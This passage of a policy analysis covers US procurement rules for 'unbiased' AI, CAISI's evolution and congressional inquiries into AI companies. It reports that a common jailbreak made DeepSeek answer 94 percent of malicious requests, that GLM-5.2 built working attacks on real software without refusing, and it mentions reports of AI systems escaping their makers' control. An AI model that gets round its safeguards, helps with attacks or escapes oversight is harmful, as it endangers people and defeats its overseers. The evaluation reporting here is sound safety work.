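- the use of red-teaming to find biased outputs;
- any training done outside the United States, and any change made to comply with the rules of another government;
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, for example with paired prompts on political topics;
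- benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy;
- controls for the customer, such as adjustable instructions or a feature that makes the model cite its sources;
- filters, prompts or fine-tuning that a reseller has added to another company's model.

Anthropic had published the paired-prompt method a month earlier. The item on other governments covers any government except the federal one, so a vendor would have to report changes it made for California as well as for the European Union. The item on filters is the most relevant to safety programs, because a full answer would describe what the developer blocks to prevent weapons development or child abuse, as well as any political filtering. But the memo calls only for a description and does not require anyone to remove a filter. Under the memo, agencies should also avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights,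 the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour.

Vought did not name a benchmark or a passing score, or explain how an official should recognise an ideological judgment. His one practical hint was that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Lawfare objected that it was unclear how OMB expected an LLM to determine whether an analysis was accurate. Its accusation that the administration gave existing contracts a free pass is overstated, because the memo tells agencies to amend those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend them.

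Agencies should identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which gives the paperwork some legal force. A company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a federal payment can face a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* reported the same potential exposure for contractors under the clause that the GSA drafted in June 2026. A vendor would find it much harder to be sure that a statement such as "this model is neutral" is true than to check that it has handed over the right system card.

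Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter to its buyers in May, and the Pentagon's templates followed in October. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Three versions of one clause

The GSA buys for much of the government, so its wording reaches more vendors than any single department's, and other agencies may copy it. The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which appeared on 6 March, required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed both principles. It restored "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as the example of a dogma, an example Vought had dropped. It was also stricter than the order on intentionally encoded partisan judgments, because it banned them without an exception for those that users ask for or can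 easily see.

The draft allowed the government to test a system at any time with its own automated benchmarks and to withhold the questions and methods from the vendor. Secrecy is reasonable because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them well. But the result of a political test depends heavily on the method, as GPT-5.5's conflicting scores showed. A vendor would not know whether an undisclosed benchmark was meant to measure one-sided default answers or unequal help with opposing requests.

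The June revision made the duty stricter and the penalty milder. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, noted that it dropped the words "commercial efforts" and simply required contractors to "ensure" compliance. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the draft also listed ways of introducing partisan judgments, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the reference documents that a model searches before it answers. Resellers often control the prompts and reference documents, so the list extended the duty to companies that had never trained a model.

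The GSA softened other parts of the clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the revised version dropped the reference to DEI, let vendors withhold trade secrets, and made them liable for decommissioning costs only if they failed to fix a fault after written notice. The March draft had given vendors no time to fix faults, although Trump's order called for it.

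After receiving more than 75 comments, the GSA issued a final version in late September as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its own regulations before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The table compares what each document requires.

| Document | Duty on the vendor | Tests by the government | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Develop the model in accordance with both principles | None specified | Decommissioning costs, after a reasonable period to fix the fault |
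| OMB memo, December 2025 | Supply four kinds of document, and more on request | Review of documents and of the vendor's own test results | Termination for default if the vendor refuses to correct a fault |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with both principles | Automated tests at any time on undisclosed benchmarks, including for "unsolicited ideological content" | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem; reasonable decommissioning costs with no cap |
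| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" compliance with both principles | Much the same, but the government must explain the basis for ending a contract | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem; costs only after written notice, up to a percentage set in each contract |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" towards factual, accurate and objective answers | Automated tests, still including "unsolicited ideological content" | Suspension at any time; costs up to 25 percent of the affected order |

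The final clause no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it responds to requests for facts or analysis, puts accuracy first and admits uncertainty, as quoted by Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The clause also drops the word "historical", which stood before "accuracy" in the order and recalled Gemini's pictures. According to Will, the phrase "unbiased AI principles" now appears mainly in a requirement to supply documents and testing methods on request.

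The final clause still allows testing for "unsolicited ideological content" but no longer requires vendors to keep such content out. A chatbot that ended an answer about tax forms with a remark on inequality would probably count. If the same chatbot mentioned climate change while explaining flood insurance, officials might disagree about whether that was ideology or relevant information. The June draft let a suspension last only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. The final wording lets the government suspend a model "at any time", so an official who dislikes an answer has less need to prove that the vendor broke a rule.

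On 20 October, the day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon issued guidance that kept the older vocabulary. Harper describes its three templates. The first is a memorandum in which the office that needs the model chooses which disclosures to require. The second is standard wording for the solicitation, which lists the documents vendors must submit, and the third is contract wording that makes the requirements enforceable. John Tenaglia, the official who issued the guidance, wrote that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory but that each part of the department may adapt the language to the risk of a purchase. A company that sells the same chatbot to the Army and, through the GSA, to a civilian agency may therefore sign two contracts with different descriptions of what the model should do.

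### The ban on refusals

One provision in the March draft could have affected safety programs more than any of the language on neutrality. It gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and stated that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" based on the vendor's "discretionary policies".

The GSA did not define "discretionary policy", which most naturally means a limit that the company has chosen and the law does not impose. A rule against writing admiring poems about politicians is one example, but so are many limits on surveillance and on help with malware or dangerous biology. The draft did not distinguish among them, so an official who wanted a model to stop lecturing about diversity could have relied on the same sentence as one who wanted it to analyse a pathogen without restrictions.

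The drafters added that the ban did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) considered this a contradiction. The four civil liberties groups told the GSA in April that training as well as policy restricts many lawful uses, so vendors would not know how to comply. A vendor could reconcile the two sentences by leaving the model's trained refusals alone and removing the restrictions that lie outside the weights, such as system prompts, usage rules and output filters. That is hardly reassuring, because measures of that kind are what separate Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1.

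The same draft, however, required vendors to notify the government within seven days of discovering a change that weakened safety guardrails in ways affecting lawful use. The groups also warned that the draft's "eyes off" rules, which limited human review of government data, could make it harder for vendors to notice that a model was malfunctioning.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban survived the June revision. Letson and colleagues listed it among the provisions that stayed largely the same. Pullin and colleagues wrote that the broad licence and the ban were both gone, and cited the replacement paragraph, which limited the licence to the work defined in the contract and to the product's commercially available features. The civil liberties groups, which had good reason to look for the ban, seem to have read the draft as Pullin and colleagues did. One of the improvements EPIC (2026) listed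 was the removal of a provision requiring systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes".

On balance, the evidence suggests that the ban on refusals was removed in June, and Will reports no such ban in the October clause. Two features of the final text could still cause arguments. First, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides conflicting vendor policies. Second, the order required models to be truthful when responding to factual questions, whereas the final clause calls for reasonable efforts to make them respond. An agency could cite that wording against a model that refuses to answer a factual question about toxins. The vendor could reply that reasonable efforts include reasonable safeguards, and it would have a better case than under the March draft.

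The Pentagon has pursued the same aim through its AI strategy. The strategy, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, calls for models free from usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications" and for "any lawful use" language in contracts. It also made "model objectivity" a primary criterion for purchases and allowed 90 days to write benchmarks for it, a deadline that a critic on the same page called unrealistic. Both demands therefore outlasted the GSA's March draft, and the lawful-use demand is central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

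### A filing for one chatbot

Suppose a reseller offers an agency a chatbot that answers the public's questions about food assistance. The reseller built it by connecting a large developer's model to the agency's regulations and writing a system prompt. The order is worth $2 million.

For the minimum filing, the reseller forwards the developer's acceptable use policy and system card, adds a user guide and gives an email address for complaints. It might finish in an afternoon. Because the chatbot will serve the public, the agency asks for the further items too, and the reseller now has to supply:

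- its own system prompt, and whatever the developer will disclose about instructions underneath it;
- a list of what the filters restrict, such as instructions for self-harm, threats and malware;
- the developer's scores on paired political prompts, with an account of the method;
- a description of its own additions, including the link to the regulations and a filter for abusive language;
- any changes the developer made to comply with European or state law.

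The reseller depends on the developer for much of this. Vought acknowledged the difficulty and told agencies to consider how willing the original developer is to cooperate through a distributor. Under the memo, the reseller does not have to hand over model weights or certify that the chatbot is neutral.

The system prompt might include the instruction "Refer to applicants by the pronouns they use," which some officials would call courtesy and others an ideological judgment. Under the executive order, the reseller could disclose the instruction and argue that it qualifies for the exception for judgments users can easily see. The March draft omitted that exception, so disclosure would not have helped if the agency considered the instruction partisan. The June draft listed system prompts among the prohibited ways of introducing partisan judgments. The October clause has no such prohibition,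 so the reseller would break no explicit rule, but an automated test could still flag the chatbot's answers as unsolicited ideological content.

After the sale, the contractor must tell the government within seven days if a developer's update to the model materially increases bias or weakens its safeguards. Vendors can only report such changes if they look for them, which gives them a reason to test every update for political bias. This is a modest example of a purchasing rule directing effort towards a contested target, although the same provision also covers safety guardrails and truthfulness.

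If the agency ended the order for cause and removing the chatbot cost $800,000, the reseller would owe at most $500,000, a quarter of the order's value. Under the March draft, it could have owed the full $800,000. The cap reduces the reseller's financial risk, but it does not cover lost business or a claim that the reseller lied in its filing.

### The case for the rule and the objections

The administration bases its argument on the difference between regulating AI models and buying them. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas. Agencies routinely specify what they buy, and a department that offers the public a chatbot under its own name has an obvious interest in what the chatbot tells people.

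Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, defended the June draft to NOTUS. He said that the government was setting out the rules in advance and that companies understood perfectly well what the contract meant. As a test, he asked whether an AI would give him the same information as a textbook. That test works for facts such as the boiling point of water, but it works less well for abortion policy, where a good textbook reports a disagreement. Thayer conceded that the government needed to learn more about how to enforce neutrality.

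The America First Policy Institute makes a better argument for disclosure. It points out that bias can enter at several stages without anyone writing it in by hand, and that users cannot see the system prompts developers give a chatbot. Disclosure lets a buyer inspect those choices without first agreeing on what a neutral answer would be. The OMB memo largely follows this approach. The GSA's drafts went further and drew the companies' strongest objections.

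The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include many government contractors, said the principles were infeasible to implement. According to NOTUS, it argued that nobody can guarantee accurate answers because language models are probabilistic, and that "nonpartisan" is too vague to turn into a technical requirement. It warned that attempts to comply could make models less accurate. In its filing, the alliance also asked the GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop LLMs. Another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google and OpenAI, asked for the unbiased-AI requirement to be removed entirely. The alliance's objection that accuracy can't be guaranteed was strong against the word "ensure" in the June draft, but it is much weaker against the wording "reasonable efforts".

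Palantir, which sells software platforms that can run other companies' models, went further and asked the GSA to withdraw the whole rule. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's AI system. It also argued that the GSA lacked independent authority to make a governmentwide rule and that the clause conflicted with the administration's own priorities. Palantir's reported objections concerned liability, legal authority and normal commercial practice, and would have applied to a clause requiring almost any property of someone else's model.

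The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed the very idea of a neutrality requirement. In their April letter with two other groups, they said that the GSA had not defined its terms, that nobody can define or measure ideological neutrality technically, and that a rule cannot be neutral while it singles out DEI as a disfavoured viewpoint. The last criticism was correct, and the GSA removed the reference to DEI in June. The claim about measurement is too sweeping, because researchers can use a repeatable test to measure whether a model gives similar help with opposing requests. But they cannot show that this is the only fair meaning of neutrality, and the GSA never said which meaning it had chosen.

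The March draft's vagueness could also have affected older safety work. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the draft gave no standard for separating ideological content from legitimate safety measures. Many companies test whether their systems treat demographic groups differently, and state laws increasingly require such tests. The firm suggested that a federal buyer might classify the same testing as prohibited ideology. A company might then be unable to satisfy both state law and its federal customer. The final clause makes this conflict less likely because it no longer prohibits ideological judgments.

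Quinn Anex-Ries of the CDT suggested that the terms could affect products the government never buys. If a developer has to alter a model for federal customers, it may not want to pay to maintain a separate version for everyone else. In practice, there would then be less difference between choosing a product and regulating the market. Developers sometimes keep separate versions, as xAI did when it sold businesses a Grok without its editorial instructions. The effect would therefore depend on whether an agency's demand required a new prompt or a new round of training.

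Most of these critics preferred the final clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the principles had been. Anex-Ries expected the pared-back version to do significantly less harm, though he thought an official could still use it to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the EFF agreed that the government should test models for bias but worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

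### Enforcement so far

In their October coverage, neither Will nor Harper mentioned a contract that an agency had refused or ended under the Unbiased AI Principles. Trump told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's Claude because of a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, even though he called the company "woke".

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the terms have no effect. The GSA clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks by early December 2026. OMB's requirements had applied to new solicitations for almost a year, but some departments took months to issue instructions. An agency can also favour another bidder without saying that a chatbot's politics influenced the choice, and a vendor can adjust a system prompt before anyone complains. If an agency suspends a model for ideological content, the vendor will want to know what questions were on the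 test and who designed it. The GSA has an agreement with CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, but the Commerce Department founded it to work on AI safety, not to judge political opinions.

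## How government safety institutes changed their work

CAISI, the centre that helps the GSA evaluate AI models, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. President Joe Biden's administration created it as part of a program that dealt with discrimination as well as bioweapons and cyberattacks. In 2025 President Trump's appointees removed most of the language about fairness from that program, kept the security tests and told the centre to examine Chinese models, including their politics. Further changes in 2026 had much more to do with secrecy and control of the centre than with model values.

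### Bias and weapons in one program

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. The order required companies training the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It also directed agencies to keep AI from discriminating against people seeking homes, jobs or public benefits.

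Biden gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards. NIST had already published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. In July 2024 it added a supplement on generative AI that lists twelve risks, including cyberattacks, false information, harmful bias, environmental damage, and help with chemical or biological weapons.

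The AI Safety Institute was a small unit inside NIST that recruited a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits to help with research. *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted*, a 2025 account of its work, mentions a national security task force and agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute's own tests of models covered less than Biden's order did. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These tested skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development, but not political opinions.

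### The charge of speech control

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, led the criticism. In a letter of 1 July 2024 to Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, he counted more than 100 actions that the order required of agencies and asked how her department was staffing the work (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Later that month the committee approved a bill to put the institute into law. Cruz objected that the bill would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. He mocked NIST's supplement for listing misinformation, environmental impacts and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among AI's risks.

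In September 2024 Cruz wrote to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, about its part in drafting the order. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reproduces his questions, including one about every federal grant RAND had received relating to misinformation, disinformation or AI. Cruz made the accusation most directly after Biden left office, in a letter about a nonprofit that had joined the institute's consortium. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he wrote that the real aim of the consortium's work on fairness was a regulatory framework for "policing speech considered objectionable by left-wing arbiters".

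According to this argument, government guidance can influence what AI models say even if no law bans anything. If NIST's guide lists misinformation as a risk, a company that follows it has to decide which claims are false and train its models to avoid them. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government then has a reason to adopt the government's view of what is false. Republicans had made the same complaint about contacts between federal officials and social media companies.

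But such an incentive is not evidence that anyone at the institute acted on it. In March 2025, the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) was still looking for evidence. It asked NIST for every message between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained terms such as "disinformation" or "harmful bias".

Defenders of the work on bias could answer that it measures whether a product works. In 2019, during Trump's first term, NIST reported that many face-recognition programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A false match can lead police to arrest an innocent person, so a police department would want to know the error rate whatever its politics. This defence is strong for face recognition but weaker for misinformation, where officials first have to agree on what is true.

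Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* said that Trump's demand for systems free from "top-down ideological bias" itself sounded like censorship from the top.

### The changes of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, in which he called for AI systems free from "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" and asked for an action plan within 180 days.

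Vice President J.D. Vance took the same message to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February, saying he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and ridiculed AI pictures of a Black George Washington, a reference to Gemini. Fortune (2025) noted that he also called for less regulation and that the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI.

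Britain did not sign either, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune reported that the British government said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation through AI. The government's announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but would concentrate on the most serious risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

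A Labour government renamed UK AISI, so hostility to "woke" AI on the British right cannot explain the change. The timing suggests that ministers wanted to stay close to Washington. They also had their own reason, since the new name better described UK AISI's best-known work, which was already on dangerous capabilities. The public evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

In February 2025, NIST staff expected the agency to lose 497 positions, and some thought the cuts would leave the US Safety Institute "gutted". The expected cuts went well beyond AI safety and included people who worked on semiconductor production. By the end of the month, the sources quoted in Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) thought that technical staff might be spared, which would protect the institute's employees. They also said that its national security work on the most advanced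 models was continuing and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

In early March, NIST sent consortium members a revised cooperative research agreement. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* describes it as an instruction to remove references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Trump's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. Universities could still study fairness with their own money, but the agreement defined the consortium's purpose, so researchers who wanted to work with NIST now had a reason to choose a different subject or describe the same one differently.

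Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the institute's new name, CAISI, on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to impose standards on them. CAISI's tasks included helping industry develop voluntary standards, as the institute had done before it was renamed.

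In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told NIST to revise the Risk Management Framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (quoted by Brookings). Cruz had picked out three similar subjects a year earlier. The resemblance is the best evidence that the fight over model values, and not only a general dislike of regulation, shaped the new instructions. An administration that only wanted less regulation would have had no reason to single out those topics in a voluntary guide.

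The table sets out what happened to the American program's tasks.

| Change | Task | Date of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Consortium objectives described as "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" | March 2025 |
| Dropped, by instruction | Misinformation, diversity and climate change as topics in NIST's risk framework | July 2025 |
| Kept | Voluntary agreements with developers, and the role of industry's main contact in government for testing | June 2025 |
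| Kept | Tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons | June 2025 |
| Kept | Security guidelines and help with voluntary standards | June 2025 |
| Added | Comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and tracking the use of foreign AI | June 2025 |
| Added | Looking for hidden access and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems | June 2025 |
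| Added | Opposing foreign rules that the department considers burdensome | June 2025 |
| Added | Publishing evaluations of Chinese models, including their agreement with Communist Party talking points | July 2025 |
| Added | Helping federal agencies evaluate AI systems | July 2025 |

The department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It did not name discrimination, or the risk of models escaping their operators' control, which has nothing to do with diversity. The words "such as" meant that these were only examples, so CAISI's focus could still include loss of control.

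Some conservatives thought that too little had changed. In *Initiative #7* (2025), MRC Free Speech America lists Biden's order among 57 "censorship initiatives" and complains that Trump's officials "simply rebranded" the institute when they could have dismantled it. The complaint is fairly accurate about model testing. Before the election, the institute had tested whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and CAISI continued that testing. The cuts mainly affected the wider NIST program, which had done most of the work on fairness.

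NIST appears to have been slow to make the ordered deletions from the framework. In late September 2026, it still listed the framework on its main AI page, along with a planned supplement on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". By then NIST had retitled the page *Super intelligence* to match the administration's preferred name for AI, but the change in vocabulary was incomplete, since "trustworthy" had been a central word in Biden's program. The listing does not show whether NIST has removed the three topics from the framework's text.

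### Testing Chinese models for party narratives

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Most of these measured ability, cost or security. In one test using a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent.

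CAISI also tested models for political content. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones.

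CAISI used the measure again on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and explained how it worked. The "CCP alignment score" is the percentage of party talking points that a model's answer agrees with, averaged across a prepared set of questions. For example, if a question about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square came with four talking points, an answer that repeated one of them would score 25 percent.

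Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and CAISI found it minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. The model may have picked up the party's positions from Chinese text, but separate training on Chinese answers could also explain the difference between languages. Kimi's 26 percent cannot be compared with DeepSeek V3.1's 12 percent because CAISI had added questions and talking points since September. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's R1-0528 on the expanded set, and it scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

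CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, which is only partly right, because it counts how many items on a list a model agrees with. A model that declined to discuss Tiananmen might agree with none of them and score well, although most people would call its refusal censorship.

The test is hard to reconcile with the administration's other instructions. In the same plan, the White House told NIST to stop referring to misinformation and told CAISI to look for Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. Someone at CAISI has to decide what is accurate before calling a narrative "inaccurate and misleading", and Cruz had objected to that kind of decision when he thought Democrats would make it.

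One can reasonably defend treating the cases differently. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a slant in their answers may reflect the wishes of a foreign government, whereas the left lean of American models probably comes largely from their training text. Some party narratives are also plainly false, and officials can check them against the record. Others, such as claims about Taiwan's status, mix facts with a dispute about sovereignty. These differences justify testing Chinese models for state influence, but they are no reason for a guide to AI risks to stop covering false information from other sources.

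Lutnick used the DeepSeek results politically, saying they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later reports fit that message less well, which is some evidence of its independence. In spring 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so that it could not choose them by their results.

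The V4 report has no test of party narratives. It covers cyberattacks, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combines the results with a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability and difficulty match. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a points scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 14 times as high. CAISI put the Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier. Most of these tasks have fixed targets, whereas a score for party narratives depends on who drew up the list.

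In July 2026 CAISI assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It again published no results on party narratives. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable one with downloadable weights when it came out. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on real software without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

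CAISI therefore counted refusals of dangerous requests as a strength four months after the GSA had proposed to ban some refusals in its contracts. The two federal agencies took different approaches to refusals, at least until the GSA dropped its proposal.

Two reports without the narrative test are too few to show that CAISI has abandoned it. Staff may have run it without publishing the results, or used their limited time to test the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks as that ability improved. But the only political test that CAISI is known to have published does not appear in its published work from 2026. Its March 2026 agreement with the GSA does not mention politics either. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the centre will help agencies measure "performance, security, and functionality". CAISI has published no test of whether an American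 model meets the Unbiased AI Principles.

### Control of the centre in 2026

By 2026 the argument in Washington was about which officials should test advanced models and who should see the results. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to a letter from Budd (2026), a Republican senator, the order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. The Commerce Department is not among the three bodies Budd names.

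Reports emerged a week later that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The GLM-5.2 assessment seems to contradict this, since it is dated 8 July and cites a share value from 17 July. The order may have covered only American models, or officials may have made an exception. The centre had stopped publishing its research by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

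Security is a more plausible reason for the silence than ideology. A public ranking of models by how well they break into computers is useful to attackers as well as defenders, and the June order deals with cyberattacks, not bias.

Republicans in Congress defended CAISI. On 25 June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would also authorise its funding. On 26 June Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, and praised its work on the weaknesses of Chinese models. Two years earlier Cruz had fought a bill to establish the same institution in law. Removing the work on fairness probably made CAISI easier for Republicans to support, although Obernolte and Budd may have valued its security tests all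 along.

The centre had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would also run the centre temporarily. By November it still had no permanent director.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to manage the centre jointly. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

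By then the centre had its third name in 16 months, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In an order of 29 September, Trump told agencies to adopt the term but did not change the legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote that in August the Commerce Department had removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. He was mainly worried about the census and economic statistics,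 but the department also oversees NIST.

Developers continued to cooperate with the centre at least until the summer. For the GLM-5.2 report, the centre's staff tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off, which they could hardly have done without the companies' help. Reuters reported in October that the centre still had a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release.

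On 29 September, companies signed Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate set of voluntary commitments. He called for "tremendous self-policing" after reports of AI systems that had escaped their makers' control. In early November, the Associated Press wrote that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will work for the companies they check, so how much the public learns will depend on what their contracts allow them to publish.

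## Government and legal pressure on single companies

A congressional committee, a state attorney general or a citizen can push one company to change a model without a new rule. A demand for documents costs money even if nobody proves a violation, because lawyers have to search and review years of messages. It also brings publicity, and some messages may be embarrassing. A lawsuit adds the risk of damages. Each side in an American case usually pays its own lawyers, so settling a weak claim can be cheaper than defeating it, and the settlement may include promises that no judge would have ordered.

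### Inquiries in Congress and Missouri

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies to investigate whether the Biden administration had coerced or colluded with them to censor speech through AI. Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta among the recipients, but not Musk's xAI. Jordan wanted their communications with the administration about moderating or suppressing content. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, the request covered five years and subjects such as "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Those terms also describe routine checks, such as whether a hiring tool marks down applicants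 of one race, so a company that had discussed such a check with an official had to give those communications to a censorship inquiry.

No company is known to have changed a model because of the letters, but such inquiries can require a lot of paperwork. In March 2026, Jordan wrote to ten companies, this time including xAI, in a separate investigation of foreign censorship. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) says companies had already handed over thousands of internal documents and communications with the European Commission.

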